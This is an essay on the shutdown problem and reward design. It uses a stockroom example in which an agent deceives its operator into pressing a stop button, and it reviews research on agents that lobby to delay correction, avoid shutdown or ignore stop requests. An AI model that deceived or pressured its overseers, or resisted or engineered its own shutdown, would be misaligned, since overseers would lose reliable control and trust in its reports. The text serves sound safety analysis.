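# Rewarding mandated actions and the incentive to bring about their triggering conditions

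## Duties with a trigger and the shutdown button

Many duties apply only when some condition holds. A lifeguard must swim out if a bather calls for help, and a computer program may have to shut itself down if its operator presses a button. The condition is called the trigger, and what the duty then requires is the mandated action. Engineers often teach artificial agents their duties by giving them reward, a numerical score, for the right conduct. But an agent that is rewarded for obeying an order may earn more by getting somebody to give the order.

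Suppose a software agent runs a mail-order firm's stockroom. It earns a small reward for each parcel it sends out correctly, and a large reward for shutting down as soon as the operator presses a stop button. The agent falsely tells the operator that it has begun wiring the firm's money to an unknown account and cannot stop. Alarmed, the operator presses the button, and the agent shuts down at once and collects the large reward. The agent has disobeyed no order, but it has deceived the operator, and the firm has lost a day's dispatches.

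Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, describe much the same thing, although they favour building agents whose only goal is shutdown. In their example, an agent meant to produce cute pictures of animals produces disturbing ones instead so that people will shut it down. They add that an agent that had learned to hack could use that skill to annoy or scare people into shutting it down.

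### Agents, reward and policies

An agent here is any system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. At each time step, the agent acts, and its action and the current state of the surroundings determine how likely each next state is. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error, a reward function assigns a number to what happens at each step, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. The agent's policy specifies what it does in every state, or how likely it is to take each action.

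Designers can easily write a reward function that rewards something other than what they meant. Goldstein and Robinson describe designers who wanted an agent to stack Lego blocks and rewarded it for the height of the second block's underside, but the agent learned to flip the block over instead.

Since an agent seldom knows for certain what will follow an action, it needs a way to compare gambles. The usual one is expected value: multiply each possible result by its probability and add up. A one-in-four chance of 100 points, with 20 points otherwise, has an expected value of 40. Most models also discount the future. In the standard set-up that Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lays out, a reward *t* steps away counts for γ^*t* times its face value, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 100 counts as 81 if it lies two steps off and as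 about 12 if it lies twenty steps off. The agent looks for the policy that gives the largest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. An agent with a low γ would hardly trouble to prepare a fright that pays off next week. It would hardly trouble with any other work that pays off next week either, which is why impatience makes a poor safeguard. An agent with no patience at all, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley remarks (Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*), would seem to us to be flailing wildly.

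Saying that an agent "wants" or "prefers" something is shorthand for how it behaves, and the argument depends only on that behavior. Thornley's example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which acts as if it knew that rooks are worth more than knights and as if it wanted to checkmate its opponent.

A triggered duty has three separate parts: a trigger, a mandated action and a reward rule. In the stockroom, the trigger is the press, the mandated action is the shutdown, and the reward rule fixes what the agent gets for each combination of the two. Designers can give the agent a compliance bonus for doing what the duty requires when the trigger holds, or set a violation penalty for doing something else. Neither depends on how the trigger came about, so the agent gets the same reward after a press it extorted as after one that followed a calm look at the logs. Whether it gains from a press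 depends on how the bonus compares with what it could earn by carrying on.

Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who picks up something foul on a walk and drops it when told to. Unconditionally, the dog prefers to eat it, but conditional on the order, he prefers to drop it. If he were given a biscuit each time he dropped something on command, he would probably obey more reliably, but he would also have a reason to look for foul things to pick up.

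### The shutdown problem

Thornley calls an agent shutdownable if it shuts down when we want it to. MuZero passes easily, since it neither knows that people could switch it off nor has any means of stopping them. A more powerful agent might have both the knowledge and the means. If it always did what people wanted, it would also shut down when they wanted, but Thornley expects that kind of alignment to be hard to achieve, and he looks for something narrower. Give the agent a shutdown button. If the button always works, if people can press it whenever they choose, and if the agent always responds, then the agent is shutdownable. The shutdown problem is the problem of designing agents that:

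1. shut down when someone presses the shutdown button (obedience);
2. do not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button (keeping hands off);
3. otherwise pursue goals competently (competence).

Competence must be on the list because an agent that does nothing would satisfy the rest. Thornley's other reason is that if the only safe agents on offer are useless, developers may build useful ones that nobody can shut down.

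Obedience is the easiest of these to test. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop at various points in records of agents at work, and gave each model a tool for checking the request's signature. Across 63,000 trials with seven recent models, the non-compliance rate was 0.8% on bug-fixing tasks, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on sessions with real developers. The highest overall rate for a single model on any of the three sets was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. No model complied in every scenario, and some kept working after confirming that the request was genuine, often because they prioritized the unfinished task.

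These low rates depend on the signature check. In an earlier round without it, Qwen's non-compliance rate on the command-line tasks was 47.5%. The team also hid false stop requests in files and query results that the agents had to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the more obedient models, stopped for 26 of the 32 false requests, while Qwen stopped for none. If an agent stops for anything resembling an order, anyone who can forge one can stop it. However, the experimenters wrote every request themselves, so the results cannot show whether an agent would work to get one sent.

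People have total control over the shutdown button only if the agent tries neither to prevent a press nor to cause one. Thornley pictures an agent with three options. It can leave the button alone, so that someone presses it with probability *g*. It can try to prevent the press, which lowers the probability to *f*, or try to cause the press, which raises it to *h*. Suppose the operator of the stockroom would press the button on 5% of days. An agent that jams the button might lower that to 1%, and one that invents a theft might raise it to 90%. Thornley calls an agent shutdown-averse if it reliably chooses to prevent the press, and shutdown-seeking if it reliably chooses to cause it.

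The more familiar worry is that an agent will prevent its shutdown button from being pressed. Both Thornley and Conitzer quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. To avoid this, the AI need only take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. But control of the guard would be just as useful to an agent that wanted the button pressed.

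Whether an agent seeks or avoids shutdown can depend on just the sign of its rewards. Martin, Everitt and Hutter, in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), model death as a state with zero reward. An agent whose rewards are positive then avoids death, and one whose rewards are negative seeks it, because ten more steps at −1 each total −10, while stopping now gives 0. Thornley proves that, under seemingly innocuous conditions, an agent that prefers the button pressed or unpressed will try to cause or prevent the press. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of interruptible AI and its governance, restates his result and calls causing the press the "perverse variant", though an agent that causes the press need be no stranger than one that prevents it.

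*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* says that designers want an agent that never spends resources to get the shutdown button pressed or to prevent it from being pressed. The same agent should readily spend resources on doing its work well. Most of the difficulty lies in getting both behaviors from one set of preferences.

### Why it matters if the agent stops anyway

When an agent tricks people into shutting it down, the most obvious loss is the work it would have done. Goldstein and Robinson accept that an agent that keeps doing this will not be much use. The loss can be far larger if people depend on the agent. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, which also explores giving an AI the goal of shutdown, Conitzer (2026) imagines a powerful system that at first cannot switch itself off. It helps people with so many things that they come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival,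 and then one day it finds a way to shut down.

The agent's actions before it stops are a more serious problem. Conitzer warns that it might make major changes in the world so that its plan for shutdown cannot fail, or launch other powerful AI systems to make sure that it stays off. Both would remain after the agent shut down. If a person controls the button, the agent has to get that person to press it, and a careful operator may fare worse than a nervous one. An odd message is enough to make the nervous operator press the button, but an operator who presses it only for a grave reason gives the agent an incentive to supply one.

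The third loss is the information that a button press provides. A press is useful because it shows that the operator has looked at what the agent is doing and decided that it should stop. Once the agent can cause the press, nobody can infer this from it. Engineers who study the stockroom shutdown will search for a theft that never happened, and an operator who has sat through three false alarms may well hesitate when an alarm is real.

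Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) builds this point into its definition of a "shutdown instructable" agent. Such an agent must obey requests to stop and ensure that the human is vigilant, meaning ready to request shutdown when continuing would do harm. It must also be cautious, so that people can always shut it down without making things worse. An agent that manipulates the human and then does the opposite of what the human says fails the test. The paper concedes that the definition still allows some manipulation, since an agent could manipulate a person into being vigilant if its other good deeds made up for the harm.

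### The requirements of 2015

The worry about agents that cause their own shutdown goes back to Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. The paper came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and the University of Oxford, and its other authors were Eliezer Yudkowsky and the same Stuart Armstrong who had written about the detonator. They called an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, and they asked at least four things of it:

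- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

This list does not explicitly mention causing a button press, though the ban on manipulation would cover the stockroom example. The paper does mention it explicitly when discussing a small formal model with three steps. First the agent acts, then the programmers either press the button or don't and the agent observes which, and finally the agent acts again. Shutting down belongs to the last step, but the agent chooses its first action knowing what it will get if the button is pressed and if it isn't, and that action can change the probability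 of a press. Soares and colleagues set out five requirements for this model, a list that later writers have shortened.

| What the agent should do | Soares and colleagues | Thornley | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down on a press or request | yes | yes | yes, in specified circumstances |
| Not prevent the press or request | yes | yes | yes, in specified circumstances |
| Not cause the press or request | yes | yes | dropped |
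| Build only successors that also obey shutdown commands | yes | left out | left out |
| Otherwise pursue its ordinary goals | yes | yes | yes |

The table does not show that Soares and colleagues place their demands on the utility function, which the agent uses to rank outcomes, while Thornley places demands on the agent's conduct. In their 2015 paper, Soares and colleagues require that the utility function give the agent no incentive to interfere with the button. They insist on this because they distrusted any design that leaves a bad motive in place and then restrains it. If a toaster burns the bread, they wrote, nobody should respond by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

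Soares and colleagues argue that an agent rewarded too highly for shutting down when ordered will try to bring about the order. If it cannot press the button itself, it has to persuade someone who can. The button is there for programmers to stop a system that behaves badly, so the obvious way to persuade them is to behave badly, and the agent might do deliberate harm. Soares and colleagues tried compensating the agent so that it would neither gain nor lose from a press, but they found faults in that too and left the problem open.

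Thorstad removes the ban on causing shutdown requests. He is concerned with agents whose actions would lead to catastrophe, and he does not assume it is wrong for such an agent to encourage people to shut it down. He has a good case against the ban's wording. If an agent discovers it is about to flood a valley and tells its operator, the operator becomes far more likely to press the shutdown button, but nobody should want the agent to keep quiet. Soares and colleagues had themselves accepted that an action can change the odds of a press without being manipulative.

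Without any ban on causing a press, though, the stockroom agent's lie violates no duty. The agent obeyed the order and did nothing to prevent it, so the only duty it violated was competence, by failing to send the parcels. A narrower rule against causing a press by deceit, threats or deliberate harm would prohibit the lie but allow the honest warning. Somebody would then have to define deceit, and the 2015 paper expresses doubt that a definition would work, because an agent that still gains by misleading people has every reason to look for a way of doing so that the definition does not cover.

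## How the reward for obeying sets the value of being ordered

Whether an agent gains from a press depends on numbers its designers choose, and a model with a single decision is enough to show how. The model below is invented for illustration and is simpler than those in the literature. The most similar published model is the three-step model of Soares and colleagues.

### A model with one decision

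The stockroom agent has a day's parcels to send out. If it keeps running, the work is worth *T* points to it, whether or not the operator has pressed the button. The designers add a compliance bonus of *b* points for shutting down after a press, and a violation penalty of *c* points for carrying on after one. The day can then end in three ways:

- The operator does not press, and the agent earns *T*.
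- The operator presses and the agent shuts down, earning *b*.
- The operator presses and the agent carries on, earning *T* − *c*.

After a press, the agent obeys if *b* exceeds *T* − *c*, or equivalently if *b* + *c* exceeds *T*. A point of penalty therefore affects this choice as much as a point of bonus.

Before any press, the agent faces a different comparison. If it is going to obey, it will get *b* with a press and *T* without one, so its trigger incentive is *b* − *T*. The penalty has dropped out of the sum, because an agent that obeys never pays it. (An agent that is going to disobey has a trigger incentive of −*c*, since a press costs it the penalty and changes nothing else.)

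Now suppose the designers rely on the bonus alone, so that *c* is 0. The agent strictly prefers to obey only if *b* is more than *T*. With a smaller bonus it ignores the press, and with a bonus of exactly *T* it is indifferent between obeying and disobeying. When *b* is more than *T*, the agent gains *b* − *T* from being ordered, so any bonus big enough to secure obedience also gives it an incentive to get the button pressed.

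Soares and colleagues make a similar point with utilities. Their agent gets a higher value for shutting down after a press than for doing anything else, so it obeys whether the two values are 1 and 0 or 1,001 and 1,000. Before the press, though, the difference between 1 and 1,001 matters a great deal, because the agent compares the value of shutting down with the value its ordinary work would bring. They prove that the agent will give up some value to make a press less likely if the shutdown value is low enough, and to make one more likely if it is high enough.

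### Five ways of turning the duty into reward

Designers may agree that an agent should work until somebody presses the button and then shut down, but still write quite different reward rules for it.

| Reward rule | Agent obeys a press if | Trigger incentive when it obeys | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus *b* for obeying a press, no penalty | *b* > *T* | *b* − *T*, which is positive | Agent seeks the press |
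| Penalty *c* for disobeying a press, no bonus | *c* > *T* | −*T* | Agent avoids the press |
| Bonus *b* for "not pressed, or pressed and obeyed" | *b* > *T* | −*T* | Agent avoids the press |
| Bonus equal to *T* for obeying, small penalty *c* for disobeying | *c* > 0 | 0 | Agent obeys and is indifferent to the press |
| Bonus *s* for shutting down, ordered or not | *s* > *T* | 0 if the agent can stop itself, otherwise *s* − *T* | Agent stops itself, or seeks the press if it can't |

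A penalty alone gives the agent the opposite incentive from the bonus, which is to avoid a press. The agent obeys because the penalty for carrying on exceeds the value of the work, but it loses *T* and gains nothing from a press.

A bonus for "not pressed, or pressed and obeyed" gives the agent the same incentives as a penalty for disobeying. An ordinary compliance bonus pays out only on days with a press, so a designer might pay it on quiet days as well to remove the temptation to bring about a press. The agent then earns *T* + *b* on a quiet day, *b* if it obeys a press and *T* if it disobeys one. A quiet day is still worth *T* more than an obeyed press, however large the bonus. Subtracting *b* from all three results changes none of the agent's choices and leaves *T*, 0 and *T* − *b*, the same results as the penalty-only rule with a penalty of *b*.

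The designers can get what they wanted by setting the bonus equal to *T* and adding a small penalty for disobeying. The bonus compensates the agent for what it loses by stopping, so it neither gains nor loses from a press. The penalty makes obeying the better choice, and a tenth of a point would be enough. For their simplest case, Soares and colleagues recommend much the same balance, in which the value of shutting down equals the most that the agent could have earned without a press.

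The last rule in the table rewards shutdown whether or not it was ordered. If *s* is more than *T*, the agent shuts down first thing in the morning and no parcels go out. Its trigger incentive is zero only because it can shut down without the operator. Goldstein and Robinson expect a shutdown-seeking agent with access to its own off-button to push it. An agent that can't reach the button has to get somebody else to press it, so its incentive is again *s* − *T*.

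Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, tried a large reward for shutdown as a remedy for faulty programming. In Carey's example, a person plays a small game with an AI system whose reward function has a one-in-ten chance of containing a sign error. The system always shuts down when the person tells it to, but it can avoid the place where the person can give that order, and a faulty system does so. With a large reward for shutting down, the faulty system no longer avoids the order, but the system with the correct reward function shuts down too, and the person gets nothing from the game.

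Designers can also combine a reward for shutting down, whether or not the button is pressed, with a penalty for ignoring a press. If *s* is less than *T* but more than *T* − *c*, the agent works until the operator presses the button, then shuts down. It still prefers that the operator not press, because a press lowers its payoff by *T* − *s*.

### What it costs to get the button pressed

An agent that gains from a press may still leave the button alone if bringing about a press is too much trouble. Suppose the operator would press on a given day with probability 0.1, and that by inventing a theft the agent can raise this to 0.9. Inventing the theft costs the agent 1 point. For an agent that obeys, the gain from manipulating the operator is then

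0.8 × (*b* − *T*) − 1.

| *T* | *b* | *c* | Expected reward if it leaves the button alone | Expected reward if it manipulates | Gain from manipulating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 0 | 10.2 | 10.8 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 10.0 | 9.0 | −1.0 |
| 6 | 10 | 2 | 6.4 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| 14 | 10 | 2 | 13.8 | 11.2 | −2.6 |

With a bonus of 12 for stopping work worth 10, the agent gains by lying. With the balanced rule, a bonus of 10 and a penalty of 2, it loses a point by lying. But if customers cancel many of the day's orders and the remaining work is worth only 6, the agent gains 2.2 points by lying under the same balanced rule, more than it gained with the bonus of 12.

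The rule fails differently if the work becomes more valuable. With *T* at 14, the bonus and penalty total only 12, so the agent ignores the press and takes the penalty. The designers can prevent this in advance by setting a penalty of 20 or 50, which an obedient agent never incurs. They can't do the same with the bonus, because it must be neither larger nor smaller than *T*.

Soares and colleagues doubt that designers could maintain this match. The designers may not know what the agent's work will be worth when they build it, and that value can vary wildly once the agent is running. An agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery has a reason to prevent its shutdown. If its prospects collapse instead, it has a reason to get the button pressed to avoid the loss.

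Small errors do no harm as long as the agent loses enough by manipulating. In the example, the agent gains from the lie only if the bonus exceeds *T* by more than 1.25 points, because 0.8 × 1.25 is 1, the number of points it loses by lying. If the agent becomes so persuasive that it loses only 0.1 points by lying convincingly, the margin shrinks to 0.125. Soares and colleagues remark in a footnote that the shutdown value has to come closer to the exact balance as manipulation gets easier. A bonus that was safe for one agent may therefore be unsafe for a more capable one, even if their work is worth the same.

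The incentive to lie also depends on whether a successful lie reduces the agent's reward. In the example above, the agent loses a full point whether or not the lie succeeds. In the model of Soares and colleagues, lying reduces the reward from the agent's ordinary work, which stops counting once somebody has pressed the button. An agent that spends the morning forging bank records sends out fewer parcels, but if the forgery succeeds, it still collects its fixed bonus. Since the forgery succeeds nine times in ten, the agent expects to lose only a tenth of a point. The gain in the top row of the table rises from 0.6 to 1.5, and the margin for error falls from 1.25 points to 0.125.

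If the operator rarely presses the button, the agent can raise the probability of a press much more than it can lower it. When that probability starts at 0.1, the agent can lower it by at most 0.1, so a trick that reduces the agent's reward by 1 point is worth using to prevent a press only if the press would reduce it by more than 10. The same trick is worth using to cause a press if the press would add more than 1.25 points. When the operator is already about to press, the agent can lower the probability much more than it can raise it, so the incentives are reversed.

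Matching the bonus exactly to the task's value can still fail if the agent has some other small interest in the button. Carey tests this by making the agent's reward for shutting down equal to the reward it would have expected from continuing. The agent then stays on course and lets the person shut it down if avoiding the place where it can receive the order carries even a small penalty, but it takes the detour if doing so brings a small reward. Carey thinks such a reward is quite realistic, since the agent might find another use for the shutdown button's hardware or computing power. A large penalty for disobedience does not help here, because an agent that never receives the order cannot disobey it.

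### A factory that lobbies

In the stockroom, the agent has one chance to influence one press. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates an agent that can repeatedly influence the timing of a press.

Holtman's agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. At first people prefer petrol cars, which are cheaper, but they gradually discover the drawbacks and decide that petrol car production should stop. They then press a button that changes the agent's rewards but does not shut it down. A new petrol car earns 2 points before the press and loses 2 points after it, while an electric car earns 1 point throughout. If the agent does not interfere, people press the button at the end of step 6.

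The agent can also lobby for an earlier or a later press. In each step when it lobbies, it builds nine petrol cars instead of ten. A number called lobbying power sets how many steps each act of lobbying moves the press. Holtman intends it to cover the agent's intelligence, the loopholes in any rules against lobbying, and how well people and their institutions can resist.

In the stockroom model's terms, each car is worth 2 points without a press and 1 point if the agent obeys, and disobedience carries a penalty of 4. The agent should therefore obey the button but prefer that no one press it, and its behavior matched this. It switched to electric cars as soon as people pressed the button, but whenever it had any lobbying power, it used that power to delay the press. With a lobbying power of 0.6, it delayed the press from the end of step 6 to the end of step 14. With a power of 1, the press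 came at the end of step 25, when the factory had no more cars to build.

Holtman then kept lobbying power at 0.6 and varied the reward for an electric car after the press. At 1.5 points, the agent built petrol cars for three steps and then lobbied five times, which delayed the press by three steps. It gave up five cars, or 10 points, to lobby, and gained three more steps in which its cars earned 20 points instead of 15. Lobbying reduces car production at once but brings its benefit only later, so an agent that discounts the future by a tenth at each step does well to wait before lobbying.

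At exactly 2 points per electric car, the agent no longer lobbied. It built petrol cars until people pressed the button at the end of step 6, and electric cars from then on. At 2.5 points it lobbied again, but now for an earlier press, starting after three steps. At 3 points it did so from the first step. Only the reward for an electric car differed between these runs.

Holtman does not recommend tuning the reward like this, because the designers would have to build the exact balance into the agent before starting it. If people instead chose the figure when they pressed the button, the agent would have a reason to lobby them over it. In Holtman's design, which builds on Armstrong's work, the agent calculates the compensation itself when someone presses the button.

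The simulated agent plans by running a copy of the simulator, so it has a perfect model of its world and doesn't need to learn. The runs therefore show which behavior a reward rule favors, but not how readily a trained system would discover that behavior.

### Repeated chances and discounted rewards

In the one-day model, a press can come only once. If the agent can try again, it may not need to lie. Suppose some harmless action, such as sending the operator a slightly odd report, has a 10% chance of leading to a press. After 22 such reports, the chance of at least one press is about 90%, the same as the invented theft achieved in one attempt.

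*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example of this with an agent on a grid of tiles. The agent has to reach a target, and on the way it must cross a tile that sometimes sends a request to shut down. A button elsewhere on the grid disables these requests. If the designers penalize or forbid refusal, the agent detours to the button so that no request can come. If they instead reward it for accepting shutdown, the agent loops back over the tile to trigger a request it would not otherwise have received.

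Hudson also trained agents on two tasks of this sort with a standard reinforcement learning method, adding either a small or a large reward for each update (a shutdown or a change of goal). Unlike Holtman's agents, these had to learn which actions earned reward. In a version of the tile task, agents showed the intended behavior very rarely at most with either reward. In the other task, agents earned reward for picking both ripe and unripe fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update that made them pick only ripe fruit. A large reward for updates brought these agents close to the intended behavior. However, they also learned to seek the update, and an agent standing next to a ripe fruit would often leave it to go after a supervised unripe one.

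If the agent starts work again after each shutdown, it can collect the bonus many times. Suppose the stockroom agent restarts every morning under the rule with a bonus of 12 for work worth 10. Raising the chance of a press from 0.1 to 0.9 then gains it 1.6 points a day, before subtracting any points it loses by doing so. With a discount factor of 0.9, gaining 1.6 points every day from now on is worth 16 points today. The agent would therefore give up at most 1.6 points to raise the chance for one day, but up to 16 for a lasting way to raise it, such as a reliable method of forging alarms.

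Conitzer raises a related problem with a button that does not really shut the agent down. An agent whose goal is to press the button might keep pressing it in quick succession, or gather resources to make sure that the press had counted. Rewarding the shutdown instead of the press would avoid this, but the agent might then find a much worse way to shut itself down. Conitzer suggests combining the two goals, so that the agent must shut down by pressing the button.

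If shutdown is permanent, *T* has to be the value of all the work the agent would still have done. Suppose that work is worth 10 points a day. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no end date, the agent's future work is worth 100 points, so a bonus of 12 would not persuade it to stop, and the designers would need a bonus of about 100. But if the job has an end date, the value of the remaining work falls as the date approaches. With five days left it is about 41 points, so an agent with a fixed bonus of 100 would gain about 59 points from being shut down. It might be honest until the last few weeks and then begin to provoke its operator into shutting it down.

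A five-step delay would be enough to remove the incentive for the lie in the top row of the earlier table, since the 1.6 points gained would then be worth only 0.94 today, less than the 1 point the agent loses by lying. The designers need to know how patient the agent is to set the right bonus, because the value of its future work depends on that too. With a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the endless job is worth 20 points instead of 100.

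### What the model assumes

The stockroom agent predicts what it will do if the operator presses, and works out what a press is worth before deciding whether to cause one. Thornley's proof that agents will try to cause or prevent a press makes a similar assumption. An agent that shuts down by reflex, without anticipating the reward, would have no reason to bring about the order.

The model also assumes that the agent objects to manipulation only because of the points it would lose. Thornley assumes that the agent is indifferent between two courses of events that differ only in what it did to the button. Thorstad replies that an agent that cares about human preferences will not be indifferent once a person has asked it to shut down. In the stockroom, if the agent disliked lying as much as losing 7 points, lying would be as bad for it as losing 8 points in all, and it would lie only if the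 bonus exceeded *T* by more than 10. This dislike would give a great deal of protection, but the agent would still be better off if the button were pressed, and a large enough error in the bonus would outweigh the dislike.

Designers might try to train this dislike into the agent directly, but Thornley argues that this would be difficult. Thorstad replies that such training is necessary only if the agent is already inclined to cause a catastrophe and resist requests to stop, which nobody has shown.

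The result depends most on the assumption that the work is worth *T* whether or not the operator has pressed. Thorstad points out that a request to shut down also gives the agent evidence that carrying on may turn out badly. Suppose that the stockroom agent normally expects 10 points from its work, but only 3 after a genuine press, because the operator has probably seen something wrong. A bonus of 5 with no penalty is then enough to make it obey. The agent would not fake an alarm to get the bonus, because it would know that nothing was wrong and that its work was still worth 10, more than the 5 it would get for stopping. A bonus alone can therefore secure obedience without giving the agent a reason to cause false alarms, provided that it learns something from a genuine press.

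Carey's game shows how easily that condition can fail. A risky action is worth 2 points if a hidden number is 0 and −50 points if it is 1, while a safe action is worth 1 point. Only the person knows the hidden number. A properly built system treats the person's advice as information and follows it. But in one case in ten, a sign error makes the system value the risky action at either 2 or 54 points. Both are more than 1, so the person's advice can't make the system choose the safe action. The error is harmless when the hidden number is 0, but in half of these cases, or 5% of all games, the number is 1 and the person loses 50 points. That is an average loss of 2.5 points over all games. Since the person can never gain more than 2 points from a game, they do better not to play.

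Adding an order to shut down did not help, because the faulty system ignored that too. Carey argues that a shutdown button is meant to stop a system when every other safeguard has failed. One of those safeguards is the system's ability to understand why somebody is pressing the button. If that has failed, a press gives the system no reason to lower its estimate of *T*, so a bonus without a penalty must again exceed *T* for the system to obey.

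## What a conditional duty says about its own condition

The stockroom agent has a conditional duty: if the operator presses the button, the agent ought to shut down. Designers who turn this duty into a reward may get an agent that seeks the press, avoids it or is indifferent to it. Part of the difficulty is that "If p, you ought to do q" has at least three readings, which differ on whether an agent that prevents p has done its duty. A second question is whether a duty that applies only under some condition can be a reason to bring that condition about. Philosophers have discussed this second question mostly in connection with promises and with having children.

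### Obligation and the best worlds

Deontic logic is the logic of duty, permission and prohibition. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright established it as a field in 1951. Its main operator is O. If p stands for "the parcels go out today", then O(p) means that they ought to go out today. An act is forbidden if there is a duty not to do it, and permitted if it is not forbidden.

Standard deontic logic is the most studied system, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006). It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could go. Relative to each world, at least one world is acceptable. O(p), which means that p is obligatory, is true if p holds in every acceptable world. Logicians can get the same result by ranking the worlds and treating the best ones as acceptable. The actual world need not be among the best, so people can fail in their duties.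 But O(p) and O(not p) can never both be true, because p would then have to be both true and false in the same acceptable world.

The stockroom example needs only three possible worlds: the operator doesn't press the button and the agent works all day, the operator presses it and the agent shuts down, or the operator presses it and the agent keeps working. Suppose this order runs from best to worst. The agent works in the best world, so it ought to work. To express what it ought to do in a worse world, a logician needs a way to write conditional duties.

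### Three readings of the same duty

From here on, p is "the operator presses" and q is "the agent shuts down". The arrow is a very weak "if … then". p → q is false when p is true and q is false, and true otherwise.

On the narrow-scope reading, p → O(q), the obligation operator O covers only q. The duty to shut down begins only when somebody presses the button. An agent that prevents the press neither meets nor breaches the duty, just as someone who never borrows money neither repays a debt nor defaults on one.

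On the wide-scope reading, O(p → q), the operator O covers the whole conditional. The agent has an unconditional duty to ensure that there is no press without a shutdown. It can meet this duty by shutting down after a press or by making sure that nobody presses. If somebody presses, it does not follow that the agent ought to shut down. In the ranking above, O(p → q) is true, yet the only best world is the quiet day, on which the agent keeps working.

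Logicians also use a two-place operator, O(q|p), which Bengt Hansson interpreted in 1969 using a ranking of worlds. This dyadic obligation is true if, among the worlds where p holds, q holds in all the best ones. In the stockroom, this means comparing only the two days with a press. The day when the agent obeys is better, so O(q|p) is true whether or not anyone presses. It does not depend on how days with a press compare with quiet ones.

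| Reading | If p is true | If p is false | If the agent makes p false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope, p → O(q) | The agent ought to do q | There is no duty to do q | It escapes the duty, which is neither compliance nor breach |
| Wide scope, O(p → q) | The agent breaches the duty unless it does q | The agent complies, whatever else it does | It complies |
| Dyadic, O(q\|p) | The best available worlds are those with q | The comparison still holds, but there is nothing to act on | The formula leaves this open |

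Both readings that use the arrow have the awkward consequence that a conditional duty can hold whatever q is. On a day when nobody presses, p is false, so p → O(q) is true for every q. It is then true that if the operator presses, the agent ought to shut down, but also that if the operator presses, the agent ought to wire the firm's money abroad. The wide-scope reading has the same problem whenever there ought to be no press, because no best world then contains a press and so O(p → q) holds for every q.

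The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports almost universal agreement that no combination of the arrow and a one-place O can express duties that apply after somebody has done wrong. Philosophers who like the narrow-scope form therefore replace the arrow with a stronger conditional, usually the kind that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed. Others prefer the dyadic operator.

As *Detachment in Normative Systems* points out, many traditional deontic logics make the dyadic formula O(p|p) true for every p. In the stockroom, this means that, given a press, there ought to be a press. This is true only because every world with a press contains a press, and it gives nobody a reason to cause one, even though it sounds like approval. It also hides violations, because a duty that there be no press disappears once one takes the press as given.

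A dyadic duty also allows exceptions. *Dyadic obligations* (2024) notes that when logicians interpret O(q|p) by a ranking, O(q|p) does not entail the same duty under p plus some further condition. The agent may have a duty to shut down given a press, but not given a press and a fire that only the agent can put out. For the same reason, O(q|p) doesn't settle what the agent ought to do after a press that it extorted.

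### Getting from a conditional duty to a plain one

To act on a conditional duty, an agent must at some point conclude that it ought to do q. Logicians call this step detachment and distinguish two kinds:

- Factual detachment infers O(q) from O(q|p) and the fact that p.
- Deontic detachment infers O(q) from O(q|p) and O(p).

The narrow-scope reading supports factual detachment, and the wide-scope reading supports deontic detachment. Accepting both can produce contradictory duties, even though each looks harmless. Suppose that a courier ought to call at the stockroom at noon. If the courier calls, the gate ought to be open. If not, it ought to be locked. The courier doesn't call. By factual detachment, the gate ought to be locked because the courier didn't call, but by deontic detachment, it ought to be open because the courier ought to have called. The example has the structure of a famous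 puzzle that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963.

Supporters of factual detachment answer that an open gate is only what would be right in ideal circumstances. *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016) cites the logicians Carmo and Jones for the view that factual detachment yields actual duties, while deontic detachment yields ideal ones. But unrestricted factual detachment has a serious drawback, because a person who is going to commit an avoidable wrong could acquire a duty to commit a slightly milder one, as in James Forrester's puzzle about a gentle murder.

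Supporters of deontic detachment have to explain what use a conditional duty is if nobody can ever act on it. They often accept factual detachment in cases where p is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any longer. This fits the shutdown button quite well, because the agent has no plain duty to shut down until the button is pressed, and the duty follows once it is, since nobody can undo the press. *Deontic Logic with Defeasible Detachment* (1995), a dissertation from the University of Georgia, found that neither camp could justify rejecting the other's rule, and that systems that allow both rules typically add restrictions involving time.

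Neither rule lets us infer that the condition itself ought to hold. If a house is on fire, the fire crew ought to drive there. The crew may also have a duty to drive there today for an inspection, but it doesn't follow that the house ought to be on fire. So O(q|p) does not imply O(p), even together with O(q). There might still be a moral reason to bring about p that the logic leaves out, and promises are a good case to check for one.

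### Promises

If you promise to walk a neighbor's dog tomorrow, you have a reason to walk it, and knowing that you will be away is a reason not to promise. But the fact that you would keep the promise is no reason to make it. You might have other reasons to make it, such as that the neighbor needs the help or that you want to prove people can trust you.

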